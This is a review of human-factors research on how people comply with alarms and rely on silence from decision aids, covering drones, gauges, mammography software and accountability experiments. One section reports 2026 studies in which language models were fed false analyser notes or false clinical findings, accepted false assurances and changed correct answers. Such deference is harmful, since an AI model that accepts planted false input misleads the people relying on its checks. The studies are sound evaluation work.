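A person who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The share of an aid's alarms that are correct is its *positive predictive value* (PPV). During a silence, the person needs the *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of silences that are correct. Both depend on the aid's *sensitivity*, the share of problems for which it gives an alarm, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases on which it stays silent. They also depend on how common problems are. If p is the share of cases with a problem,

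PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

Suppose an aid screens 1,000 cases, 50 of which have a problem. Its designers can set it to give an alarm on fairly weak evidence (the lenient setting) or only on strong evidence (the strict setting).

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
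| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Alarms | 140 | 54 |
| Correct alarms | 45 | 35 |
| **PPV** | **32%** | **65%** |
| Silences | 860 | 946 |
| Correct silences | 855 | 931 |
| **NPV** | **99.4%** | **98.4%** |

An alarm is twice as likely to be correct at the strict setting as at the lenient one. But the chance of a problem when the aid is silent nearly triples, from 5 in 860 (0.6 percent) to 15 in 946 (1.6 percent). Someone whose aid moves from the lenient to the strict setting should therefore comply more with alarms and rely less on silence. A single level of trust in the aid could not produce both changes, because it would have to rise and fall at once.

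The aid distinguishes problems from harmless cases about equally well at both settings. Signal detection theory calls this ability d′ and separates it from the tendency to report a problem. The aid's d′ is 2.56 at the lenient setting and 2.58 at the strict one.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, summarise Meyer's argument that compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV. A simple decision rule shows why. Suppose that ignoring a real problem costs m, acting needlessly costs f, and the person has no other information. Then acting is worthwhile when

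P(problem) > f / (f + m)

The probability of a problem is the positive predictive value (PPV) after an alarm and 1 minus the negative predictive value (NPV) when there is no alarm, so each probability depends on only one of the two values.

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50 percent, so the person should act on alarms from the strict setting but not from the lenient one. If ignoring a problem costs 100 times as much as acting needlessly, the threshold is about 1 percent. The person should then act on every alarm, but can safely do nothing during a silence only at the lenient setting. (People can usually check before they decide, and the cost of checking then matters too.)

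### Experiments with drones and gauges

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested whether people respond this way in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and monitored the drone's systems. An aid was meant to sound an alert when a system failed. When the aid missed more failures, only reliance fell. When it gave more false alarms, both compliance and reliance seemed to fall, but the evidence for the effect on reliance was weak. Participants typically encountered only two or three errors of the type the aid mainly made, and the measure of their performance on the other tasks was not very sensitive.

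In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work while tracking where 39 student pilots looked. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

The results mostly fit Meyer's distinction. After an alert, pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges if their aid was prone to false alarms, 4.5 seconds if it was perfect, and 4.0 seconds if it was prone to misses. During quiet periods, pilots spent 18.6 percent of their time looking at the gauges if their aid was prone to misses, and 5.7 percent if it was perfect.

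However, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid also spent 11.3 percent of quiet periods looking at the gauges, not much less than the 13.0 percent for pilots with no aid. This aid caught almost every failure, so the pilots had little reason to watch so closely. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the aid in general. But the aid had also missed one failure, which alone could have made them doubt that no alarm meant no failure.

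In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) removed this ambiguity with an experiment that they published in a journal the following year. Thirty-two students, in four groups of eight, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a target while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the monitored system failed in half of them. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The third group had a false-alarm-prone aid that caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the fourth had a miss-prone aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

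This design separates the two predictive values as much as possible. With the false-alarm-prone aid, only 56 percent of alarms but all silences were correct, and these figures were reversed for the miss-prone aid. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

The table shows the main results from this experiment and from the eye-tracking experiment.

| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
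|---|---|---|---|
| **Responses to alarms** | | | |
| Pilots: time to first look at gauges | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Students: time to respond to a correct alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students: agreed with correct alarms | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| **Responses to silence** | | | |
| Pilots: time spent looking at gauges | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Students: agreed with correct silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |
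| Students: tracking error before any alarm or failure | 98 or 131 | 243 | 182 |

(The text of the 2006 report gives a tracking error of 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but also says that the perfect aid helped, so these figures may be the wrong way round.)

Misses had no visible effect on how students responded to alarms. False alarms slowed their responses to correct alarms and were associated with worse tracking in the seconds before an alarm or failure. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues infer from the poor tracking that the students were watching it anyway. They conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance.

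But someone can watch the gauge during a silence without doubting the silence. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start. A student who looked at the gauge early may have been preparing to check an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because these students were slower to respond once the alarm sounded. That isn't a strong objection, since students who had to check whether each alarm was true could well have looked early and still needed longer to decide.

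The students' final answers also show little loss of reliance. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 92 percent of its correct silences, compared with 93 percent for those with the perfect aid. So false alarms may have affected how students divided their attention without affecting what they decided when the aid was silent.

In the same data, students reported a failure on 35 percent of false alarms but overlooked only 5 percent of the failures that the aid missed. Wrong output thus did more harm than missing output, as in Wickens's 2015 experiment on advice. However, the false alarms and the misses were given to different students, and some of the wrong reports were probably just misreadings of a difficult gauge.

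### When an aid makes both kinds of error

Real aids usually both miss problems and give false alarms, so Wiczorek and colleagues tested aids that did both. Sixty students in Israel looked for the digit 3 in blurred images of nine digits, each shown for two seconds, and classified each image as "threat" or "no threat". In two of the four blocks of trials, a red or green cue before each image indicated whether it contained a threat. Students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

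For two groups, the red cue was correct 90 percent of the time, while the green cue was correct 75 percent of the time for one group and 95 percent for the other. For two more groups, the green cue was correct 90 percent of the time and the red cue 75 or 95 percent. Each comparison changed one predictive value and kept the other constant.

Wiczorek and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted a student's threshold for reporting a threat. With z as the function that converts a proportion to a standard normal score, the threshold is

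c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower c means the student reports threats more readily. Compliance is c without a cue minus c after a red cue, and reliance is c after a green cue minus c without a cue. For example, suppose a student without a cue detects 70 percent of threats and wrongly reports a threat on 30 percent of the other images, so c is 0. If these rates rise to 90 and 60 percent after a red cue, c falls to −0.77 and compliance is 0.77. If a student ignores a cue, the measure for that cue is zero.

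The accuracy of the green cue had no significant effect on compliance, but the accuracy of the red cue affected reliance. Students relied on green cues when red cues were correct 95 percent of the time. When red cues were correct only 75 percent of the time, students showed no reliance on green cues, even though green cues were correct 90 percent of the time.

*Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, a 2014 journal paper by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, probably reports the same experiment. It adds that response times followed the same pattern. The students' subjective estimates did not, since neither irrelevant value significantly affected them. The paper describes reliance and compliance as "separate, but related, forms of trust".

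With only 15 students in each group, the first result doesn't establish that misses have no effect on compliance. Also, the effect on one response may be significant and the effect on the other not, even if they differ only by chance. To show the asymmetry, researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects.

The experiment also didn't test silence, because the green cue signaled that there was no threat. People may treat a green light that appears on every safe trial differently from an alarm that hasn't sounded.

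### Does trust spread across the whole system?

On a rival account, people form one impression of a system and apply it to everything the system does, so an error in one part lowers trust in the other parts. A driver whose navigation app gives a wrong direction may stop believing its traffic reports. On this account, a false alarm makes people think the aid is generally unreliable, so they also trust it less when it is silent. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) applies this idea to compliance and reliance in a simulated aviation task.

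Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their main finding is compatible with a single level of trust. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 10, and people respond promptly to alarms if it is above 4 but leave the gauges unwatched only if it is above 8. If misses lower trust from 10 to 6 and false alarms lower it to 3, misses will reduce only reliance, while false alarms will reduce both responses.

Other results in the table are harder to explain this way. Compared with pilots who had the false-alarm-prone aid, those with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges sooner after an alert but watched them more during quiet periods. If each group had a single level of trust in its aid, the group with more trust should have looked sooner after an alert and watched the gauges less during quiet periods. The students' final answers followed the same pattern as the pilots' looking. Students with the miss-prone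 aid agreed more with correct alarms (100 percent compared with 93) and less with correct silences (82 percent compared with 92), though the second difference is only just significant on a one-sided test. The students' tracking does not show this reversal, because it was worse on average with the false-alarm-prone aid, though not significantly so.

These reversals are good evidence against a single level of trust, but participants in both experiments were told which error their aid would make. People who know that an aid never gives false alarms can work out that its alarms are reliable. People who have to discover an aid's faults themselves may be more likely to form one general impression of it. However, Bahner and colleagues found that experiencing missed alarms in training reduced later omission errors but not commission errors, which suggests that people can also learn the difference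 from experience.

The effect of false alarms on reliance also has possible explanations other than spreading trust. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms may distract people from their other work, which would explain the poor tracking without any change in trust. False alarms may also be easier to notice than misses. In the visual scanning experiment, however, every trial had a visible cue and feedback, so both kinds of error should have been equally noticeable. Wiczorek and colleagues reply that people might still pay more attention to trials with an alarm.

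They also suggest that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them less willing to do nothing. The students gained or lost the same number of points for either mistake, so the scoring gave them no reason to fear a miss more. The word "threat" and the task's resemblance to airport security may still have given them one.

Studies of mammography, however, suggest that people can rely on the absence of an alarm even when most alarms are false. On the figures used earlier for 10,000 women, fewer than one in 200 of the software's marks was correct. In the 2004 experiment, readers with the software still recalled fewer patients whose cancers it had not marked than readers without it. As Alberdi and colleagues argue in their 2009 paper, readers correctly learn that software that makes so many marks leaves few cancers unmarked.

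False alarms can therefore reduce reliance on an aid by making it seem incompetent, or increase reliance on its silence by making it seem overly cautious, as with the smoke alarm. The experiments don't show what determines which effect is stronger. Experience with the aid may matter, since the mammogram readers had used the software in an earlier trial, while the students saw only 200 cues.

### What partial independence means for a single cause

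The evidence suggests that compliance with alarms and reliance on silence are partly independent, although false alarms sometimes also affect how people respond to silence. This counts against the simplest version of the single-cause claim, that each person has one level of dependence on an aid and a high level produces both errors. People using an aid that often misses problems can follow every alarm and still watch carefully when it is silent. They are then at high risk of a commission error when the aid gives its first false alarm, but at much lower risk of an omission error when it misses a problem.

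The same psychological process, not looking for independent evidence, could still produce both errors. People might fail to check alarms because they believe alarms are usually correct, and fail to search during a silence because they believe silences are usually correct. The two beliefs could differ even if the process is the same. Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model could accommodate this if it had separate complacency potentials for alarms and for silence.

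Changes in compliance and reliance also don't show that either was excessive. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a way to measure excess by comparing a person's threshold after an alarm or a silence with the best threshold for that situation. In the visual scanning experiment, the students would have done better on average if they had just followed the cues. With the more accurate aids, their d′ was 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second, but the cues alone would have given 3.03. The students depended on the aid too little, so the experiment shows what affects compliance and reliance but not what makes them excessive.

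Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups aids with the same record of misses but different numbers of false alarms, then having both aids miss the same problem. If false alarms reduce reliance, the group that had seen more of them should make fewer omission errors. Both groups could then receive the same false alarm, so that researchers could compare commission errors. The groups would also need the same total number of alarms, or a difference in how often alarms interrupted them could explain the result. The experiments with drones and gauges didn't separate the effects of misses, false alarms and alarm frequency, so they are a weak guide to how changing an alarm threshold would affect omission errors.

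### AI agents that use tools

Two studies from 2026 tested language models in place of people. The models received findings from other software, which served as the decision aid.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in functions, which are short sections of a computer program. Each function had a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely said that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it needed, and others falsely said that a repaired function lacked it.

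The model deepseek-chat detected 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances about the same parts of the code. False alarms instead raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly judged safe, from 67 to 79 percent. The model often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

Liu and Gao then fixed their prediction in advance and tested seven other models. On average, false assurances moved the models' verdicts 11 percentage points towards what the notes claimed, while false alarms moved them 6 points away. The difference between the two effects was 16 points (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 24).

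The models seem to have checked alarms more often than assurances. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in 28 percent. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. So it could usually refute a false assurance, but often didn't unless asked to check. But another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

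An assurance, like silence, gives the model a reason to stop looking, but accepting a false one is still a commission error. The study also included a condition closer to silence, in which the notes were true but concerned other parts of the function. The two models that Liu and Gao tested this way had almost the same accuracy as with no notes. This gives no sign of an omission effect, but the figure averages vulnerable and repaired functions, so a rise in correct "safe" verdicts could hide a fall in detection.

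Roy and colleagues tested whether the apparent source of a false finding affects whether models keep or change a correct answer about a medical image. They used four models, all from one company. The strongest model changed its answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding appeared as a radiologist's statement, but in only 1 of 13 when a software tool reported it. The weakest changed its answer in most cases either way. The radiologist's statement was ordinary text, while the tool's finding was structured data that the model received only if it requested it, so the difference could be due to how the finding was delivered rather than its source. When the tool falsely denied an abnormality, the models changed correct answers about as often as they did overall. This gives no clear sign of the asymmetry that Liu and Gao found, though the study had only 20 images.

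These studies show that a system can treat alarms and assurances differently even without boredom, tiredness or a second task. Those conditions may still explain much of what people do. The studies can't show whether trust in a tool's alarms affects trust in its silences, because each model judged each case without a history of the tool's earlier errors. They also can't provide error rates for people, because training may have made the models unusually ready to agree with what they read. Giving human programmers the same functions and false notes would be a practical test of whether they also check alarms more than assurances.

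## Can an aid cause these errors without over-reliance?

Calling both errors over-reliance implies that people depended on the aid more than they should have, even if it makes no claim about psychology. Some researchers argue that people can make omission errors while depending on an aid no more than they should, or even while distrusting it. If so, over-reliance is the wrong name for some of these errors, whatever else they have in common.

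### Missing a failure while checking often enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure is not in itself evidence of complacency. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time. If they divide their attention as well as possible, they will rarely look at a system that rarely fails, so they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

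In 2003, Moray proposed judging people by how often they check, not by what they miss. In his terms, people are complacent if they check less often than the best strategy requires and sceptical if they check more often. He called checking at the best rate "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered.

For an aid that supports separate decisions, a simple rule gives the standard. Suppose that the aid is silent, a check costs k and always reveals a problem, and missing a problem costs m. Then a check is worthwhile when

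P(problem, given silence) × m > k

In the 1,000-case example, whether it is worth checking cases where the aid is silent depends heavily on the aid's setting. At the lenient setting, 5 of the 860 silences were wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 172 times (860/5) as bad as a check. At the strict setting, 15 of 946 silences were wrong, which lowers the threshold to about 63 times.

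Suppose preventing one miss is worth the effort of 100 checks. At the strict setting, checking all 946 silent cases would prevent 15 misses, which is worth 1,500 checks, so people should check. At the lenient setting, checking all 860 silent cases would prevent only five misses, which is worth 500 checks. A sensible user would then check none of the silent cases and miss all five problems. An experimenter would record an omission rate of 100 percent, even though the user had not over-relied on the aid.

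The omission rates in the experiments therefore can't show over-reliance by themselves, because they cover only the occasions when the aid failed, while the decision to check depends on all the occasions when it was silent.

The rule justifies skipping a search, not ignoring evidence a person has already seen. A driver who happens to notice the exit sign has a new reason to doubt the app's silence, so the chance of a problem is no longer the average for all silences. The rule also assumes that a check always works. If a check finds only half of the problems, the break-even ratios double.

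Moray was mainly concerned with continuous monitoring, where people have to decide how often to look. Suppose that someone busy with other tasks glances at a gauge at irregular moments, on average f times per second. If a fault lasts d seconds, the chance of missing it is e^(−fd). If the aid misses λ faults per second, the average cost per second of glances and missed faults is

kf + λm × e^(−fd)

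This cost is lowest when

P(miss) = e^(−fd) = k / (λmd)

as long as the right-hand side is less than 1. For example, if each fault lasts 10 seconds, the aid misses one every 20 minutes and a missed fault costs as much as 600 glances, the best chance of a miss is 1 in 5. The person should look about every six seconds, and will still miss a fifth of the faults. (Glancing exactly every ten seconds would catch them all with fewer glances, but people with other work can rarely keep such a rhythm.)

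People can also choose to depend on an aid. As Alberdi and colleagues report in their 2009 paper, Wickens and Dixon argued that people may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it to save their attention for other tasks. This is most likely when they have a lot to do.

### Did people check less than they should have?

Parasuraman and Manzey replied to Moray in their 2010 review by citing experiments that measured checking directly and compared it with a normative model, which specifies what people ought to check. Participants checked less than the model required, so the evidence of complacency didn't rest on their errors alone.

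This reply is less convincing for omission errors than for commission errors. It relies on AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, where participants in the main experiments never had to decide whether to check the system when there was no alarm. Someone who only partly checks a diagnosis may still watch the instruments closely when no alarm sounds.

The model's strict standard also does not account for whether each check was worth the time. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, a student might reasonably estimate about a 5 percent chance that the next one is wrong. A full check would then be worthwhile only if a wrong repair were worse than doing 20 such checks. That would surely be true on a real spacecraft, but a wrong repair in a simulation has very little consequence for a student.

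Parasuraman and Manzey could respond that the researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, so students who skipped checks didn't follow their instructions, whatever they thought the checks were worth. Following instructions is a reasonable standard for judging whether people did their job, but failing to meet it doesn't show that the students misjudged the aid.

Outside the laboratory, the person who has to do the checking is often not the person harmed by a missed error. Looking up a medicine takes a hurried doctor a minute, but the patient is the one harmed if skipping it lets an error through. Skipping the check could therefore be in the doctor's interest and still be over-reliance once we count the harm to the patient. Moray and Inagaki's defence is more persuasive when the hospital has given the doctor too much to do, because then even a doctor who cares only about patients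 has to leave some things unchecked.

In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance summarises, Gemma Innes-Jones recommended asking whether the person perceived the risk and whether they were willing to accept it, instead of using the label "complacency". In terms of the checking rule, people can misjudge how likely a problem is or how bad it would be to miss one.

Aerossurance applies her idea to a near miss on a British railway in May 2015. Track workers walked back from a job with trains still running because they had done so earlier that day without incident. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. No decision aid was involved, but users of an aid can make the same inference after it has given no warning a few times and nothing has gone wrong.

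A short run of correct silences is weak evidence of how often an aid misses a rare danger. The chance that 20 silences in a row are all correct is 89 percent at the lenient setting and 73 percent at the strict one, so a user who has seen such a run can hardly tell which setting their aid has. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a check, they should check the aid's silences at the strict setting and not at the lenient one. A user who guesses the setting wrong may depend on the aid more than its accuracy justifies without having been careless with the evidence.

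Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, came closer to testing Moray's argument on unsignalled failures. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and then used the model to estimate the loss from how participants in earlier experiments had monitored.

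People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently, which gives Parasuraman and Manzey some support. But the participants' monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with the view that complacency caused the poor performance, presumably because complacency should grow as people get used to automation that works.

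Neither result is decisive. An inefficient strategy doesn't necessarily involve too little checking, since people can also waste effort by checking at the wrong times. People learning a new task may also become more efficient even if complacency is slowing their progress.

The model also implies that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This conflicts with the checking rule unless a miss is so much worse than the effort of a glance that frequent checking is worthwhile at every level of reliability tested. Whether people count as complacent therefore depends on how bad the researchers assume a miss is compared with a glance. It is well established that some people check less than they were told to, but much less clear that people who make omission errors check less than is worthwhile.

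### Other routes to an omission error

Moray's argument still assumes that people miss problems because they check too rarely to catch them all. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe several other ways an alerting aid could make people miss problems. They use "omission error" broadly, to include cases where a person misses a problem that the aid flagged but that the person would have found without the aid.

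An aid can lead people to search less. This is over-reliance if they trust the aid too much and hand the job over to it. But it can also be what Alberdi and colleagues call "normative reliance", where searching less is rational because the areas the aid leaves unmarked rarely contain cancer. They think normative reliance is especially likely when examining every mark already takes more time than readers have.

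A reader can also notice a suspicious feature and take the absence of a mark as evidence that it is harmless. The rules for the mammography software forbade this, as a reader who had decided to recall a patient was not supposed to reverse that decision after seeing the marks. Alberdi and colleagues call it "explicit diagnostic misuse" because readers could recognise that they were breaking a rule. But breaking the rule isn't always irrational.

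Suppose a reader thinks that a feature has a 20 percent chance of being cancer, and would recall the patient for anything above 5 percent. The software marks 90 percent of cancers and 30 percent of harmless features that look this suspicious. If it leaves the feature unmarked, the odds of cancer change by a factor of 0.1/0.7, or one-seventh:

0.20/0.80 × 1/7 = 0.036, which is a probability of about 3.4 percent

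On these figures, the reader is right not to recall the patient. But if the software finds only half of the cancers that look like this one, the factor is 0.5/0.7, the probability falls only to about 15 percent, and the reader should recall the patient. So a reader can over-rely on the absence of a mark by applying the software's average performance to a type of cancer that it often misses.

Readers may also demand stronger evidence before recalling a patient without a mark. A moderately suspicious feature might lead them to recall someone if they had no software, but with it they might wait to see the marks before deciding. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can be a reasonable response to a useful aid, whether or not it is intentional. A screening programme can handle only so many recalls, so if the marks lead to extra recalls, readers have to recall fewer other patients.

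For example, imagine a clinic that can recall 50 patients out of every 1,000, ten of whom have cancer. Without software, its 50 recalls include seven of the cancers. The software then prompts ten new recalls, which include two more cancers. To make room, the readers drop the ten least suspicious of their previous recalls, one of which was a cancer. They now find eight cancers instead of seven, but one patient goes home who would have been recalled without the software. Her case is an omission error caused by the aid, and it comes from a policy that helps patients overall. (Readers can overdo this adjustment, in which case they do over-rely on the aid.)

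The remaining ways an aid can cause errors don't involve following it. Marks take time to process, and radiologists often want to work out why the software placed each one. Suppose a reader has 60 seconds for each patient and spends 10 seconds on each of two marks. That leaves 40 seconds for the rest of the image, even if the reader thinks the marks are worthless. A more sensitive aid can make this worse because it usually produces more false alarms.

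Finally, a correct mark may appear among several obviously false ones, and the reader may dismiss them all as meaningless, including the one on the cancer. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, because the reader gives a correct alarm too little weight. However, the aid caused the error only if the reader could have found the cancer without any marks.

| Route | Is it over-reliance? | Can it occur when the user distrusts the aid? | Can it occur when the aid correctly flags the problem? |
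|---|---|---|---|
| Searching less because there is no alarm | Only if the person searches less than is worthwhile | Yes, if the person leaves the work to the aid anyway | No |
| Taking the absence of an alarm as evidence | Only if the person gives it too much weight | Yes, if they are very unsure of their own judgement | No |
| Demanding stronger evidence to act without an alarm | Only if the person raises the standard too far | Yes, if others' use of the aid fills the available places | No |
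| Losing a true alarm among false ones | No | Yes, distrust is the cause | Yes |
| Running short of time because of alarms | No | Yes | Yes |

People who distrust an aid may still over-rely on it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that people may hand responsibility to an aid just because it is there, much as people make less effort in a group. They also suggest that people lean on an aid they don't trust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better source of information. The researchers report finding evidence of this with cancers that were hard to detect. Someone who does this may well depend on the aid more than its accuracy justifies, so asking people how much they trust an aid is a poor test of over-reliance.

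Alberdi and colleagues present the scheme as a list of possibilities. They describe reduced search, diagnostic misuse and the raised threshold as conjectures, "possibly just three very plausible examples" among many, and say their diagram of causes is likely incomplete. They also expect the importance of each cause to vary between systems, users and cases.

Their evidence comes mainly from their mammography studies. They say the software's effects there could not be attributed to complacency and could coexist with distrust. This claim is too strong for the 2004 experiment, which did not record how readers searched. Readers with the software recalled fewer patients whose cancers it had marked correctly, as would be expected from the last two routes, but they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

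With better records, researchers could distinguish between these routes to error. An eye tracker could show whether readers had looked at the missed cancer. If they had, their ratings of each feature before and after seeing the marks could show whether a missing mark had changed their minds. To test for time pressure, researchers could add correct marks elsewhere on the image and check whether readers missed more of the unmarked cancers, and whether the effect disappeared with unlimited time.

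### Are there similar routes to commission errors?

Alberdi and colleagues left commission errors out of their scheme for lack of space, but some of the same reasoning applies. Someone who would otherwise act on every alarm should check an alarm first if the chance that it is false, multiplied by the loss from acting needlessly, is greater than the loss from checking.

At the lenient setting, 95 of the 140 alarms were false, so a check is worthwhile if acting needlessly is more than about 1.5 times as bad as the effort of checking. At the strict setting, 19 of 54 alarms were false, and the ratio is about 2.8. These ratios are far below the 172 and 63 for silences, because problems are rare in this example and an alarm is much more likely to be wrong than a silence. Moray's defence therefore applies to few unchecked alarms here, although it would apply to more if the aid's alarms were nearly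 always right.

Checking can also take too long. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about nearby aircraft, and Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message as genuine and respond immediately. If a pilot obeys a false alarm when another display would have shown that no aircraft was nearby, this is a commission error by the standard definition, but the pilot followed the instructions. Any over-reliance would then come from the instructions. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning are harder to excuse, since by their own account the warning alone was not enough to justify doing so.

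The effect of time pressure on commission errors is harder to predict. A reader with too many marks to examine has less time to notice that one is wrong, but may also dismiss marks without examining them properly. When most marks are false, readers doubt the true ones, and the same reasoning could lead them to accept false marks when most are true.

Using an aid's output as evidence can produce both errors. In the earlier example, the reader recalls patients with more than a 5 percent chance of cancer, and the software marks 90 percent of cancers and 30 percent of harmless features. Without the software, the reader would give one patient's feature an 8 percent chance of being cancer and another's a 3 percent chance, and would recall only the first patient.

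Now suppose the software leaves the first feature unmarked and marks the second. The probabilities become about 1.2 and 8.5 percent, so the reader recalls only the second patient. If the first patient has cancer and the second does not, the reader has made an omission error and a commission error. Both come from weighing the software's output correctly, so they can share a cause that is not over-reliance. These errors alone would not distinguish this reader from one who follows the software blindly. But over many patients, the reader who weighs the evidence correctly should make better decisions than either the software or an unaided reader.

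## Do the two errors need different remedies?

Experiments on reducing the two errors also test whether they share a cause, since a remedy that acts on a shared cause should reduce both.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors with an aid when they expect to answer for their performance. Among their 181 participants, those held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for speed or for how well they tracked a moving target did not.

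The speed and tracking groups served as a control. If simply expecting to be evaluated made people more alert, all the groups should have improved. Since only some did, accountability probably worked by giving people a reason to check whether they were right.

This is the best evidence that one remedy can reduce both errors. It doesn't show that the errors have one cause, because someone who wants to be accurate might both scan the gauges more often and take a contradictory reading more seriously. The three researchers gave the errors partly different causes, attributing omissions to lapses of vigilance and commissions to a mixture of overlooking information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior.

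Holding professional pilots accountable had less effect. In the 1998 experiment with the false fire warning, Mosier, Skitka and Heers also varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Since virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, most of this difference was probably in omission errors. The finding also comes from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, whether or not anyone holds them to account.

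In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were accountable. In combat, such errors include firing on one's own side and failing to identify an enemy, so a lower total could result from fewer mistakes of either kind.

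In practice, it also matters which errors people are held accountable for. A hospital that reviews only missed cancers gives its radiologists a reason to search the unmarked tissue, but also a reason to accept false marks, because the hospital doesn't review needless recalls.

### Telling people about the errors

In Skitka's second experiment, 96 crews (48 students alone and 48 pairs) flew the simulated task under one of three sets of instructions. Some crews were told they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others were told they had to. The rest also had to check every directive, and were taught that people tend to over-rely on decision aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid each. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

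| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 (64%) |
| Must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| Must check, with both errors explained | 2.59 (43%) |

Skitka found that explaining the errors reduced commission errors, while the "Verify" prompt did not. Neither had a significant effect on omission errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, with Rosenblatt, published what appears to be the same experiment in 2000, and concluded that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The figures are consistent with both statements, because training reduced commission errors without preventing them. Students who knew about the errors still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. It would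 therefore be a mistake to read the later statement as saying that training has no effect.

The effect of training is also less certain than Skitka reports. She gives an F of 12.80, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. If each group had 32 crews, her means and standard deviations give an F of only about 3.8. The variance between the groups is about 12.6, so 12.80 may be a copying error. Crews who had the errors explained to them still did significantly better than crews given the usual instructions. But they averaged 0.72 fewer errors than crews simply told that they must check, a difference that could well be due to chance, although Skitka reports it as significant.

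The result for omissions is even weaker evidence of a separate cause. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors, with a standard deviation of 1.81, and about half made none. If explaining the errors had reduced omissions by a third, as it did commissions, the average would have fallen by about 0.6. A comparison between two groups of 32 crews would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training can reduce commission errors, but poor evidence that it affects them more than omissions.

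There is still a plausible reason to expect such a difference. A directive appears at a particular moment and names a particular instrument, so a student who has learned to check directives knows when and where to look, whereas one who has learned to watch for unannounced events has to keep watching everything. However, the "Verify" prompt appeared at the right moment and didn't help. People may soon stop noticing a word that accompanies every directive, right or wrong.

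### Adding a second person

In the same experiment, pairs made about as many errors of each kind as students flying alone. This is surprising, because two people watching independently should miss an event only when both miss it. The observed miss rate for unannounced events, averaged across solo students and pairs, was 31 percent. Independent watching would produce that average if solo students missed 43 percent and pairs missed about 19 percent (0.43 × 0.43). With 48 crews of each kind, a gap that large would almost certainly have been statistically significant.

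So the partners must have tended to lapse at the same time, or one partner's vigilance made little difference to what the crew did. The division of work may have contributed, since only the pilot worked the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to do and could help only by speaking up. Pairs might do better if one member had no other task, or if the co-pilot couldn't see the aid and had to rely on the instruments.

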